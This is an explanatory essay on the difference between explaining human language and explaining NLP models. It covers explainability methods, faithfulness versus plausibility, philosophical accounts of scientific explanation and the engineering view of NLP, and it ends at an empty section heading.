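# Explaining Language and Explaining Models: Two Different Goals in NLP Research

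## What explanation means in language research and in explainable AI

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that builds programs to work with human language, for example by translating, summarising, answering questions, grading essays or writing text. NLP researchers use the word "explanation" for two things. Sometimes they want to explain why people speak and write as they do, as linguists and psychologists also do. At other times they want to explain why a program produced a certain output. The second kind of explanation has become a large field of its own, called explainable AI or interpretability. For *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, Calderon and Reichart (2024) collected about 2,000 papers on interpreting NLP models.

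In this field, a model is a program that turns an input into an output, or the theory that such a program embodies. Most current models are neural networks, which are long sequences of simple arithmetic operations whose numerical settings come from training on examples rather than from a programmer. A language model is a network trained to predict words from the words around them. A linguistic phenomenon is a regularity in how people produce, understand, judge or learn language.

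Suppose a biographer writes, "Marie Curie moved to Paris in 1891. She studied physics at the Sorbonne." A few pages later, after a passage about Curie's daughter Irène, the biographer writes "Marie Curie" again. Grammar allows the name or the pronoun in both places, but linguists know a good deal about when speakers choose each. Arnold reports in *Hearing Pronouns Primes Speakers to Use Pronouns* (2025) that speakers favour pronouns for someone they have just mentioned, for the subject of the previous sentence, and when only one person is being discussed.

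Making the same choice is a standard NLP task. Researchers blank out the references in a text, and a model fills each blank with a pronoun, a name or a description such as "the physicist". Van Deemter (2023) uses this task as a case study in *Dimensions of Explanatory Value in NLP Models*. Researchers can therefore ask both why the biographer wrote "she" and why the model output it.

### What explainability research produces

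Explainability is the degree to which people can find out why a model gave its outputs. Calderon and Reichart define explaining as extracting insights into a mechanism of an NLP system "and communicating them to the stakeholders in understandable terms". The stakeholders may be developers, users, regulators or scientists. Local explanations concern a single output, which is what a doctor wants for a single patient, while global explanations concern the model's general behaviour.

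The most familiar kind of explanation is the rationale, the part of the input text that a system presents as the reason for a decision. If a model fills the blank in the second sentence of the Curie example with "she", the rationale might be the highlighted words "Marie Curie" in the sentence before. Feature attribution is finer-grained and gives every input word a score. Researchers can compute the scores by deleting each word in turn and measuring how far the probability of "she" falls. Another method, very common for some years, is to take the scores from the attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to a later step of the network's computation. Software then displays the scores as a heat map over the text.

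A probe is a small separate classifier that researchers train to read some property off a network's internal states, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing a text. In *What can Neural Referential Form Selectors Learn?*, Chen, Same and van Deemter (2021) studied networks that choose between pronouns, names and descriptions. They trained probes for eight properties that might influence the choice, most of them from the linguistic literature. One probe predicted whether the text had already mentioned the person. On a score out of 100 that weights both answers equally, it reached between 84 and 91, depending on the network, against 47 for a baseline that always gives the more common answer. Another predicted whether the person was the most frequent one in the text, and scored only 52 to 63, compared with 48 for random guessing. The data may explain much of this weak result. The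 texts averaged 1.4 sentences, and 87% of the references in them were first mentions, so a network could do well at the task while learning little about longer stretches of discourse.

A high probe score can show that a network encodes some information without showing that the network uses it. Wisniewski (2024) makes this point in *Introduction au numéro spécial sur l'explicabilité des modèles de TAL* and compares it to the difference between correlation and causation. For example, a network might encode the fact that the reader already knows about Curie, but choose "she" based on other information.

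This is why researchers turned to causal intervention, in which they change something in the model and observe how the output changes. Suppose a network outputs "she" when the text has just mentioned Curie, and "Marie Curie" when it has mentioned Irène since then. A researcher can copy one internal state from the run on the first text into the run on the second. If the output changes from "Marie Curie" to "she", that state affects the choice. Mechanistic interpretability relies heavily on such experiments to identify the computations inside a trained network, down to individual components and their connections. It mostly interests people who build models. Calderon and Reichart found that researchers outside NLP rarely use explanations of internal components.

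### Faithful and plausible explanations

Any of these products can be convincing and wrong. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities that researchers often confuse. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing. It is faithful if it accurately reports what produced the model's decision. Some systems, for instance, have an extra component that learns from human-written explanations to write a one-sentence justification. It might output "because Marie Curie is the subject of the previous sentence", which a linguist would find plausible, when the network actually picked "she" because pronouns are common after full stops.

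The difference matters most when someone acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to reflect the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case, because it gives the judge a reason to trust the prediction that has no basis in the model.

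They argue that asking people to rate explanations therefore cannot measure faithfulness. People who need an explanation don't already understand the model, so they can only judge whether the explanation looks right. They also reject checking whether users do better work with the explanations. Their counterexample is an invented system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking heat maps, and their results would improve, even though the heat maps had nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

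Researchers therefore test faithfulness on the model itself. In an erasure test, they delete the words that the explanation ranks highest and check whether the decision changes. Attention weights did badly under related tests. *Why Attention is Not Explanation* (Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten, 2020) reviews two studies from 2019. Jain and Wallace scrambled the attention weights of trained networks and in some cases lost no performance. Serrano and Smith set weights to zero, sometimes more than 90% of them, and the outputs often stayed the same. If the attention weights were the reason for the output, very different weights should have led to a different output. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that some of the test tasks were too easy to need attention, and that weights altered after training do not fit the rest of the network, which was trained with the original weights.

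Grimsley and colleagues go further and conclude that attention cannot give causal explanations at all. Following the philosopher James Woodward, they hold that an intervention supports a causal explanation only if it is surgical, meaning that it changes one variable and holds fixed the others that also affect the outcome. Attention weights depend on everything the earlier layers compute, so in their view nobody can manipulate them surgically. This seems too strong, because a researcher can freeze the earlier layers of a network and change only the attention weights. But Wiegreffe and Pinter's worry still applies to the resulting network. Training would not have produced that combination of parts, so its behaviour may reveal little about the original network.

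Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no method will ever be perfectly faithful, because every explanation simplifies and so must go wrong on some inputs. They would rather have researchers measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task and kind of input.

### What counts as a scientific explanation

Philosophers of science have argued about explanation for much longer, and with phenomena in mind, not software. The modern debate goes back to a paper of 1948 by Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim. In the fuller version that Hempel gave in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), to explain something is to show that it was to be expected. His deductive-nomological account (from *nomos*, Greek for law) treats an explanation as an argument. Its premises are particular facts and at least one general law, and its conclusion, a description of the thing that needs explaining, follows from them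 by logic. For the explanation to be true, all the premises must be true. Applied to the biographer, it would look like this:

- Fact: Curie was the subject of the preceding sentence.
- Fact: the text has brought in nobody else since.
- Law: writers of English use a pronoun for a person when, and only when, both of these conditions hold.
- Conclusion: the biographer wrote "she".

Without the law, the two facts would just be things that happened earlier in the text. But not every true generalisation can serve as the law. Hempel gives the example of a school board whose members are all bald. This generalisation doesn't explain why any one member is bald, because someone with a full head of hair would not have lost it by joining. For the same reason, "All the pronouns on page 12 refer to Curie" doesn't explain why any one of them does.

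The law in the argument about "she" is false. Grammar does not determine the choice, and Arnold notes that speakers doing the same experimental task differ a good deal in how many pronouns they use. Language has few laws without exceptions, so Hempel's other account, inductive-statistical explanation, suits it better. In this kind of explanation, the law is statistical, and the premises make the conclusion probable rather than certain. Van Deemter's short version of the requirements is that the data should be probable given the theory, compared with other theories, and that the theory itself should be probable. He interprets these requirements in Bayesian terms and bases his criteria for evaluating NLP models on that interpretation.

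Aina, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Does referent predictability affect the choice of referential form?*, supply a candidate for the statistical law: the better the context predicts who or what is mentioned next, the less explicit the expression. They hid references in English texts and had a model guess from the surrounding words who or what each one meant. From the probability *P* that the model gave to the correct answer, they calculated the surprisal, −log₂ *P*, which is zero when *P* is 1 and grows as *P* falls. Across 9,758 references to people and things already mentioned in the texts, as surprisal rose from average to one standard deviation above average, the estimated probability of a pronoun fell from 0.43 to 0.34, and that of a full noun phrase such as "the physicist" rose from 0.33 to 0.42.

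This has some problems as an explanation of the biographer's "she". *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language* (Valentino and Freitas, 2022) reports that Hempel wanted the statistical premises to give the conclusion a probability close to 1, far above the 0.43 here. On van Deemter's comparative wording, the law can still have some explanatory value if it makes the observed pattern of choices more probable than its rivals do. But when Aina and colleagues added simpler factors to the analysis, such as how many sentences back the last mention was, surprisal still separated pronouns from full noun phrases but no longer from names. Recency and the form of the previous mention therefore better explain the choice of "she" over "Marie Curie". The theory's own probability is also disputed. Speakers plausibly save effort where the context is clear, but some earlier experiments found more pronouns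 for predictable people and others found no difference.

Critics of Hempel raised a deeper objection, that one can deduce a cause from its effect even though the effect does not explain the cause. Valentino and Freitas illustrate this with the standard example of a flagpole. One can deduce the length of the pole's shadow from the pole's height, the position of the sun and the laws of optics, and this seems to explain the shadow. One can equally deduce the pole's height from the length of the shadow, but nobody thinks that the shadow explains the height. The imaginary pronoun law has the same defect. Given "she", it follows that Curie was the subject of the preceding sentence, but the pronoun did not make her the subject.

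The mechanistic account explains a phenomenon through the causes that make up its mechanism. *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a minimal definition of a mechanism for a phenomenon as parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for it. To explain the phenomenon is to identify those parts and activities, which the entry distinguishes from citing its causal history. When someone heats a balloon and it expands, the heating is part of the causal history, and the inner working is faster molecules striking the skin harder. In the biographer's case, the recent mention of Curie belongs to the history, and the inner working would be whatever goes on in a writer's head between having Curie in mind and writing "she".

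Psychologists have partly explained how speakers choose pronouns. Speakers first decide whether to use a pronoun and then choose its form ("she", "he" or "they"), a distinction made in *Number Attraction in Pronoun Production*. Experiments in *Representations underlying pronoun choice in Italian and English* examined the first step. Speakers of both languages used fewer pronouns when they could also have meant another character in the scene, but not when the nouns for the two characters were similar in meaning or sound. These results suggest that the characters compete in the speaker's mind but the nouns do not, so speakers decide whether to use a pronoun before they search for words.

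Arnold tested whether another part of the mechanism might be that a word is easier to produce just after hearing it. Participants took turns with an experimenter telling stories from cartoons. Among those who heard the experimenter use only pronouns at the critical points, pronoun use rose from 5% to 38%, while among those who heard only names it rose from 2% to 10%. But when the experimenter alternated, participants used pronouns 24% of the time just after hearing one and 21% just after hearing a name, which was not a reliable difference. If hearing a word made it briefly easier to produce, the effect should have appeared immediately. Arnold concludes that ease of production probably doesn't drive the choice, and says that the mechanism remains little understood. For now, psychologists have several how-possibly explanations of the choice of "she", which describe how it could come about,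 but no complete how-actually explanation, which would describe the mechanism that actually produces it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports broad agreement that Hempel's account does not capture how scientists build and judge explanations, but there is no agreement on a successor. Grimsley and colleagues list six theories in three families: logical ones such as Hempel's, causal ones such as Woodward's, and functional ones, which define an explanation as whatever answers a why-question in its context or gives people a sense of understanding. They complain that NLP researchers tend to write as if explanation were a single thing that everyone will recognise on sight. As a result, some papers describe their explanations in causal language and then evaluate them by whether users feel that they understand.

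The theories differ on what counts as an explanation. Van Deemter observes that Hempel did not require an explanation to be intelligible to anyone, so a correct derivation that no human could follow would count. It would not count under Calderon and Reichart's definition, because it would not communicate anything in understandable terms. Van Deemter's own complaint is that much of what NLP researchers call explanation explains a piece of software, and that readers may take it for an explanation of language.

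## The argument that explaining a model is not explaining language

Van Deemter (2022), in *The Role of Explanatory Value in Natural Language Processing*, wrote that explaining language had become a secondary concern in mainstream NLP. He argued that it should be a main goal of the field, and that making models explainable is a different goal. The 2023 article makes a more modest proposal, calling for several quality criteria besides performance, but it keeps the distinction between explaining language and explaining models and adds an argument for it.

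Van Deemter distinguishes explaining a natural phenomenon, such as some aspect of language use, from explaining a model, which is a piece of software. He does so in reply to the possible objection that NLP already does plenty of explaining, since much of its research aims at explainability. An explanation of language has to fit what people do, so when the software gets language wrong, even a complete explanation of the software leaves people's behaviour unexplained.

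Van Deemter quotes nobody who makes this mistake, but there are examples in other sciences. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) discusses scientists who interpret models to find out what predicts crop yields or personality traits. These scientists know they are describing a model, yet they often imply that their findings also hold for the real world.

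### The essay grader

Van Deemter's example is a program that sorts student essays into good (pass) and bad (fail). It performs terribly, but it highlights admirable rationales in each essay. These help users decide whether to trust the program and help developers improve it. For example, if the program passes essays because of their page numbers, a teacher has good reason to ignore its grades, and the developer can remove page numbers from the training data. But nobody can learn what makes an essay good from the rationales, because by assumption the model "does not know the difference".

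Even the practical uses depend on what people already know about essays. The teacher distrusts the program because teachers know that page numbers don't make an essay good. If the rationales highlighted good topic sentences instead, the teacher might trust the same program even though its results were just as bad. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows a similar problem with saliency maps, the image counterpart of rationales, which highlight the parts of a picture that mattered. For one photograph of a dog, the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". Saliency maps tend to highlight edges whatever the label, so they could be identical even if the model were always wrong.

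This example uses invented numbers to make van Deemter's point precise. Suppose that teachers have judged 50 essays good and 50 bad, and that a grader passes every essay that contains the word "moreover" and fails the rest. The table shows its results on two imaginary collections of essays.

| Invented collection | Good essays with "moreover" | Bad essays with "moreover" | Correct decisions | Good essays among those passed |
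| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 30 + 20 = 50 of 100 | 30 of 60 (50%) |
| Second | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 45 + 45 = 90 of 100 | 45 of 50 (90%) |

In both collections, the rationale for a pass is the word "moreover", and this explanation is perfectly faithful. The grader fails a passing essay if the word is deleted and passes a failing essay if the word is added. But in the first collection, half of the essays with the word are good, and so are half of those without it, so the word carries no information about quality and the grader does no better than a coin toss.

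In the second collection the rationales look the same, but now they reflect a real regularity. An essay is good with probability 0.9 if it contains "moreover" and 0.1 if it doesn't. When the odds are even, settling whether an essay is good takes one bit of information, and the word supplies about 0.53 of that bit. Someone who studies this grader therefore learns something about how students write, namely that most of those who write good essays use "moreover".

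The word "moreover" still isn't what makes the students' essays good. Perhaps practice in building arguments leads students both to write better essays and to use more connecting words. A researcher could test this by adding "moreover" to the 45 bad essays that lack it. The grader would then pass every bad essay, and if the teachers still judged them all bad, as they surely would, its accuracy would fall from 90% to 45%. The change in the grader's decisions would confirm the explanation of the grader, but the teachers' unchanged judgments would count against "moreover" as an explanation of quality, and a researcher who looked only at the grader would miss that evidence.

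Van Deemter's stated reason, that the model does not know the difference between good and bad essays, applies only to the first collection. With 90% accuracy, the grader does distinguish good essays from bad ones, although it relies on a sign of quality rather than a cause of it. Van Deemter says the gap between explaining a model and explaining a phenomenon is "starkest" when the model fits the phenomenon badly, which leaves open how large the gap is when the fit is good.

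### Four combinations

A model can be explainable or opaque, and separately it can be informative or uninformative about language.

| | Informative about language | Uninformative about language |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explainable | A regression that relates the use of pronouns to how recently the text mentioned the person | The "moreover" grader at 50% accuracy |
| Opaque | A neural network whose guesses measure how well the context predicts who comes next | A neural network that grades essays no better than chance, for reasons that nobody can trace |

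The grader at 50% is enough to establish van Deemter's conclusion, because one fully explained model that reveals nothing about language shows that explainability does not suffice for explaining language. Explainability is also not always necessary for learning about language. Aina and colleagues used a neural network to measure predictability when they found that writers use fewer pronouns for less predictable people and things. They needed evidence that the network's guesses tracked predictability, but not an explanation of how it produced them.

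Informativeness comes in degrees, and the grader at 90% falls between the table's two columns. The table also leaves open whether explaining a model can help explain language. Explaining a model could be one of the better ways to find out what is in the data, as some researchers outside NLP believe.

### How a model works and how the world works

Rudin writes that researchers in explainable AI use "explanation" for an account of a model's workings, "as opposed to an explanation of how the world works". She considers the word misleading even in that narrower sense. Many methods build a second, simpler model that imitates the outputs of the first, and the imitation may use quite different information. The news organisation ProPublica built such an imitation of COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that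 age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so an imitation that uses race could match the predictions of a program that doesn't. She prefers to call such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends".

For high-stakes decisions, Rudin recommends models that people can understand directly. This solves the problem of faithfulness but not van Deemter's problem, because the "moreover" grader is already about as understandable as a model can be. Her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid suggests an indirect benefit, though, because understanding the model there helped people correct their beliefs about the world. Different algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data produced much larger gains and exposed false assumptions about how the data had come about.

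In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez makes a sharper distinction, calling explanations in AI "incommensurable" with those that philosophers of science discuss. One of his reasons is that a scientific explanation has to be true, whereas explanations of opaque networks are usually simplifications that are strictly false. Van Deemter's argument doesn't depend on this premise. The explanation of the "moreover" grader is true and complete, but it explains an essay's grade rather than its quality. It would also satisfy Hempel, with the grader's rule as the law and the presence of the word as the particular fact.

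Others think researchers can also interpret models to learn about the world. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) divides interpretation methods into those that address "how does the model work?" and those that address "what else can the model tell me?" Someone asking the second question may not care about the model at all. Lipton writes in the paper's published version, "The real goal might be to explore the underlying structure of the data".

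The associations people find in a model need not be causal. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. The association was real, presumably because hospitals treated these patients more aggressively. A hospital that took it for a medical explanation and treated them less aggressively would have removed the care that kept them alive. Lipton hopes only that interpreting models can help researchers come up with hypotheses for scientists to test.

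Freiesleben and colleagues work out what researchers can learn before any such test. They complain that the literature mixes up two reasons for analysing a model, auditing the model itself and drawing inferences about the world. In a traditional scientific model, they say, every part stands for something. Their example uses real data on Portuguese pupils and predicts the mathematics grade, out of 20, as

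10.46 + 0.77*x*,

where *x* is the number of points by which the pupil's grade in Portuguese exceeds the average. The 0.77 has a plain meaning. Pupils who are one point better in Portuguese are on average about three quarters of a point better in mathematics. A neural network that uses all the available facts about the pupils predicts better and reduces the mean squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but its individual weights don't correspond to anything about pupils.

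Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the network as a whole still represents the probability of each mathematics grade given the other facts. Suitable methods can recover aspects of this distribution and estimate the uncertainty. They have to probe the network with realistic combinations of facts, because its outputs for pupils who could not exist give information only about the network. Without additional assumptions, however, the results are associations. For the "moreover" grader on the second collection, the corresponding result is the probability of 0.9. This is knowledge about the essays, which is more than van Deemter's example would suggest, but it doesn't explain their quality.

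### Whether better models close the gap

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a perfect explanation of a perfect model may not be as good as an explanation of the phenomenon itself. Researchers check a model's reliability by comparing its predictions with what actually happens, and an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. Neither check compares how the model works with how the phenomenon works, so a model and its explanation can pass both even if the model reaches the right outcomes in the wrong way. Oh and Jin support this with three cases, each with a model that agrees more closely with the phenomenon than the last.

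The first comes from DeGrave and colleagues, who in 2021 trained networks to detect a viral respiratory infection on chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images. Saliency maps correctly showed that they relied partly on laterality markers, the labels that mark left and right. The positive and negative images came from different sources, which the networks could identify from the markers. Their performance fell by about half on images from new hospitals. The "moreover" grader would fail in the same way at a school where nobody had taught the pupils to use the word.

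In the second case, the misleading feature predicts the answer everywhere. Suppose that sick patients always lie in a slightly different position from healthy ones. A network that detects the position will then make the same predictions as one that detects the disease, and testing them at more hospitals will not tell them apart. Researchers have to produce a counterexample deliberately, for instance by altering an image or by finding a ward that positions everyone alike, and this requires prior knowledge of the disease. Language researchers can produce counterexamples more easily, since anyone can type "moreover" into a bad essay, but they too must first suspect that the model relies on that word.

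The third case is a model that matches the phenomenon on every possible input. Oh and Jin point out that two such models could still work differently inside. For example, two programs might both choose between "she" and "Marie Curie" exactly as the biographer would in any text. One might first decide whether to use a pronoun and then search for words, as the experiments on Italian and English suggest that speakers do. The other might score all the candidate expressions together and output the best. Faithful explanations of the two programs would describe different mechanisms, but the programs' choices would not show which mechanism writers use. A researcher who studied the right program and concluded that writers work the same way would be correct only by luck.

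For language, Oh and Jin seem to go too far in saying that reliability and faithfulness cannot establish counterfactual relations, meaning what would happen if something were different. An essay with "moreover" deleted is another essay, so a grader that agreed with the teachers on every possible essay would agree with them on the edited ones too. A faithful account of which edits change the grader's grades would then also show which edits change the teachers' grades. This works because the text affects the teachers' grades, whereas an X-ray image does not cause an infection. The account would still not explain how the teachers get from the text to the grade. In practice, nobody can check every possible essay, and ordinary test sets contain few of the odd ones, such as bad essays full of "moreover", on which a grader is most likely to go wrong.

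Researchers could also try to build a model that has to work the same way as the phenomenon. Oh and Jin reply that the researchers would then have supplied the structure themselves rather than discovered it by explaining the model. Such a constraint also applies only at the level of detail its designers specify. A program built to decide on a pronoun before searching for a word may still make that decision by arithmetic unlike anything that happens in a writer's head.

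They conclude that reliability and faithfulness alone never justify a how-actually explanation. They allow that an explained model can suggest a how-possibly explanation, but it needs other support before scientists should take it seriously. That support can come from existing theory, evidence about systems whose workings are already known, or experiments on the phenomenon itself.

Linguists have a similar worry about accurate language models. English requires a subject even when that subject refers to nothing, as in "It is raining". *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) notes that a model trained on English may produce such sentences correctly, but that this alone doesn't explain why English requires the "it", which traditional linguistic theories try to explain. It also reports a debate about whether stronger evidence linking an opaque network to the phenomenon it models would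 be enough for explanatory understanding.

### From an explained model to a tested hypothesis

Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, are more hopeful about what explainable AI can contribute to science. They distinguish a narrow and a broad reading of the field. On the narrow reading, which they illustrate with Rudin's remark about how a model works, explainable AI explains only the AI. On the broad reading, which they take from Lipton, researchers can also ask why a model succeeds, by looking for the real-world processes that produced the patterns it exploits. Van Deemter's criticism fits the narrow reading. On the broad reading, some of this research does aim to explain the phenomenon being modelled, although it may not succeed.

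Boge and Mosig's clearest example comes from particle physics. Chang and colleagues statistically removed information about certain physical quantities from the data and found that a network became far worse at telling signals from background. This showed which information the network had been using, but not how the network stored or processed it. Boge and Mosig therefore count the method as explainable AI only in the broad sense. A researcher could do something similar with essays by deleting the connecting words and training a new grader on what is left. If the new grader still reached 90%, connecting words would not be necessary for telling good essays from bad.

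They also discuss AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's network for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an example of how much such results depend on other research. It predicts the shapes very well but does not explain how proteins fold. Guo and colleagues found in 2022 that its confidence scores for each part of a shape could be used to measure how flexible that part is. They could establish this only by comparing these scores with simulations of moving proteins, which already contained explanatory information about flexibility.

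On Boge and Mosig's account, the output of an interpretation method becomes useful when researchers combine it with background knowledge to form a hypothesis about the world. The hypothesis then has to face new evidence, beyond the data used to train and test the model. Ideally, this evidence is something that the hypothesis explains and its rivals do not. They borrow a measure of how well a hypothesis *H* explains a piece of evidence *E*, given what researchers already know:

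(P(*H* given *E*) − P(*H* given not-*E*)) / (P(*H* given *E*) + P(*H* given not-*E*))

The measure runs from −1, when the hypothesis would perfectly explain the absence of the evidence, to 1, when it perfectly explains the evidence. A value of 0 means the hypothesis is irrelevant to the evidence.

Two hypotheses could explain the "moreover" grader's 90% result. The word itself may improve an essay, or practice in building arguments may lead people both to write good essays and to use the word. Both hypotheses fit the second collection. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that they are equally probable at the start and are the only possibilities. A researcher adds the word to the bad essays and has teachers mark them again without knowing about the change. There is a 95% chance that the marks stay the same if practice is the explanation, but only a 10% chance if the word itself helps.

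If the marks stay the same, the probability of the practice hypothesis rises from 50% to about 90%. On Boge and Mosig's measure, it scores 0.89 as an explanation of the result, while the hypothesis that the word itself helps scores −0.82. If the marks had risen, the second hypothesis would have been a much better explanation. The rationales gave the researcher a reason to try this word, but the evidence about what makes an essay good came from the teachers.

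## The case for performance and explainable decisions alone

A researcher who adds "moreover" to bad essays wants to know what makes an essay good, but a school that buys a grading program wants correct grades and a reason to give a pupil who complains. Much of NLP serves customers like the school. On this view, most NLP is engineering, and engineers owe their users working systems and decisions that people can check, but they don't owe anyone a theory of language.

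This view dates back to at least the 1990s, when some researchers called their work "language engineering". *Software Infrastructure for Natural Language Processing*, from 1997, describes the aim as solving large real-world problems "in a robust and predictable way", and notes that no theory of language was universally accepted. *A General Architecture for Language Engineering (GATE)* suggests that US funders tied money to measured performance, which encouraged researchers to use whatever worked, even where theory favoured something else.

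Machine translation moved away from linguistic analysis, as Popescu-Belis (2026) recounts in *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language*. Early designs followed linguists' levels of analysis. A program would work out the word forms, then the syntax, then a logical representation of the meaning, and generate the translation from that. These systems were very expensive to develop. In the 1980s, a team leader reportedly said, "Whenever I fire a linguist our system performance improves." From the 1990s, programs that counted short word sequences in large collections of text overtook the earlier systems, although such counts have little in common with human linguistic abilities. Neural networks then replaced the counts.

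Someone who can build a clock understands how to measure time, but Popescu-Belis doubts that someone who can build a chatbot therefore understands how human language works. In this account, language technology has not substantially deepened our understanding of how minds process language. Linguists may regret this, but customers who want a translation are no worse off.

Critics describe the field in similar terms. *On Tables with Numbers, with Numbers* (2024) complains that computational linguistics has become "a domain-specific engineering discipline", whose models contain no hypotheses about language and so can fail only by performing badly. An engineer could accept this as a fair description of a tool. In the survey *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), 67% of respondents agreed that most NLP work is of "dubious scientific value". An engineer need not mind if they meant only that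 the work isn't science, but if they meant that its questions are ill-posed and its results meaningless, it would be bad engineering too.

### When performance saves lives

The argument for performance is strongest where mistakes do serious harm. In Copenhagen, a program transcribed emergency calls and estimated every second how likely it was that someone was in cardiac arrest. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports on 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 concerned a cardiac arrest. The program recognised 85.0% of these, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers, and its developers didn't need a theory of how frightened people describe a collapse to achieve this.

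Some critics of explainability argue that preferring a simpler but less accurate program would put patients at risk. They also point out that doctors use some drugs even though nobody knows why they work. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* replies that hospitals let only specialists operate X-ray machines, because the machines can fail in ways that their users need to control. This is a good reason to understand the device, but not a reason to have a theory of what it measures.

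The Copenhagen trial also suggests that performance alone may not be enough. When the program raised an alert during a call, Blomberg and colleagues displayed it to the dispatcher in a randomly chosen half of cases. Among confirmed cardiac arrests, dispatchers recognised 93.1% of 318 with the alert and 90.5% of 336 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*P* = 0.15). Dispatchers would have caught the 22 arrests they missed despite the alert if they had followed every alert. But more than four in five alerts were false, and the program gave no reasons that might have helped dispatchers identify the true ones.

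Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, considers the lack of explanation a plausible cause, but notes that nobody has studied why the dispatchers ignored alerts. Poor training and the many false alarms may also have contributed. The result still fits a rebuttal in the 2025 review *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, which argues that accurate output doesn't automatically improve patients' health, because people respond to an algorithm differently than to their own judgment.

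More direct evidence comes from radiology, although it concerns images rather than language. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays with the help of AI. Those who saw explanations of the AI's output reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the scores on diseased and healthy images) of 83.8%, against 79.1% for those who saw the output without explanations. Both groups detected about 90% of the diseased cases, so the explanations seem mainly to have prevented false alarms. For the reason Jacovi and Goldberg gave, this doesn't prove that the explanations were faithful, but the improved accuracy is what an engineer would hope for.

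### Who needs which explanation

People want different things from explanations. The table applies the main cases to the emergency-call program.

| Who asks | Question | What would answer it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Why does the program miss some cardiac arrests? | The causes of its errors, sometimes down to internal components |
| Patient or caller | Why did nobody send an ambulance? | The reason for one decision, in plain words |
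| Dispatcher | Should I act on this alert? | The words in this call that triggered it, within seconds |
| Regulator | Does the program work as well for callers with an accent? | Error rates for each group |
| Scientist | How do people describe a cardiac arrest? | Patterns across thousands of calls, followed by tests on new ones |

Calderon and Reichart give real examples of most of these needs. Developers have located and edited the neurons in which a network stores a fact. European data-protection law gives people affected by automated decisions a "right to explanation". A regulator, by contrast, may only need to check that a model performs equally well for two groups, which doesn't require knowing the cause of any single decision. Lissak and colleagues interpreted a model's representations of Facebook posts to make a scientific finding, and identified boredom as a new risk factor for suicidal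 thoughts.

A physician or dispatcher has to act on one case, and often has information about it that the program lacks. A dispatcher who sees that the words "he's not breathing" triggered an alert, and who heard that the caller was talking about a dog, can dismiss the alert. Knowing that mentions of breathing generally raise the program's estimate would not help, since they also do so in calls where the alert is right.

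A scientist who studies how people report emergencies needs more than the words that mattered in one call, because those may reflect one caller's habits or an accident of that conversation. The scientist needs to know how often people use the phrase with and without a cardiac arrest, and whether the pattern holds for other callers. Calderon and Reichart found this difference in the research literature. In healthcare, 66.5% of the papers on interpreting NLP models used local explanations, while in neuroscience 75% used global ones.

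Of the five people in the table, only the scientist is asking about language. The other four need an accurate account of the program, or just of its errors. This supports the engineering view, at least for systems whose users are not scientists.

### What practitioners say

Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, asked people who work with explainable NLP what they use it for. They contacted 94 experts and, between December 2023 and September 2024, interviewed 15 in nine countries, ten from industry and five from universities. The interviewees' projects included detecting hate speech, matching résumés to jobs and processing insurance claims.

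Most participants wanted to justify a model's decisions, so that users would trust it or so that it would comply with regulations. Others wanted to debug it. Dhaini and colleagues sorted the answers with an existing scheme of four purposes: to justify, to control, to improve and to discover. They put nobody under "discover"; the closest answer came from a data scientist who mentioned "knowledge extraction". Fifteen people who mostly build applications can't represent the whole field, but even the five academics did not say that they used explanations to learn about language.

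Explainability was a main requirement in the work of seven interviewees, an extra feature for five and neither for three. All the interviewees used SHAP or LIME, two popular feature-attribution methods that score each input word. They wanted explanations to be faithful and easy to understand. Eleven of the 15 said their current methods were insufficient for their goals, so on this evidence engineers are still some way from providing decisions that people can check.

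The interviewees named ten obstacles:

- The field lacks agreed definitions and guidelines.
- An explanation that makes sense to an engineer may mean nothing to a client.
- Regulations such as the EU AI Act don't make clear what they require.
- The methods need a lot of computing power and memory.
- They are often too slow for live use.
- The usual methods become infeasible for very large models.
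- Models that are explainable by design often perform worse.
- Nobody agrees on how to measure the quality of an explanation, and human-written explanations for comparison are scarce and costly.
- Some of the software lacks maintenance.
- Good explanations are harder to get for languages other than English, and for subjects that the engineer doesn't know.

A theory of language would do little to remove most of these obstacles. The last one does involve knowledge of the world, but in the interviewees' example, an engineer can't interpret explanations of medical texts without medical knowledge.

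### The photo-caption company

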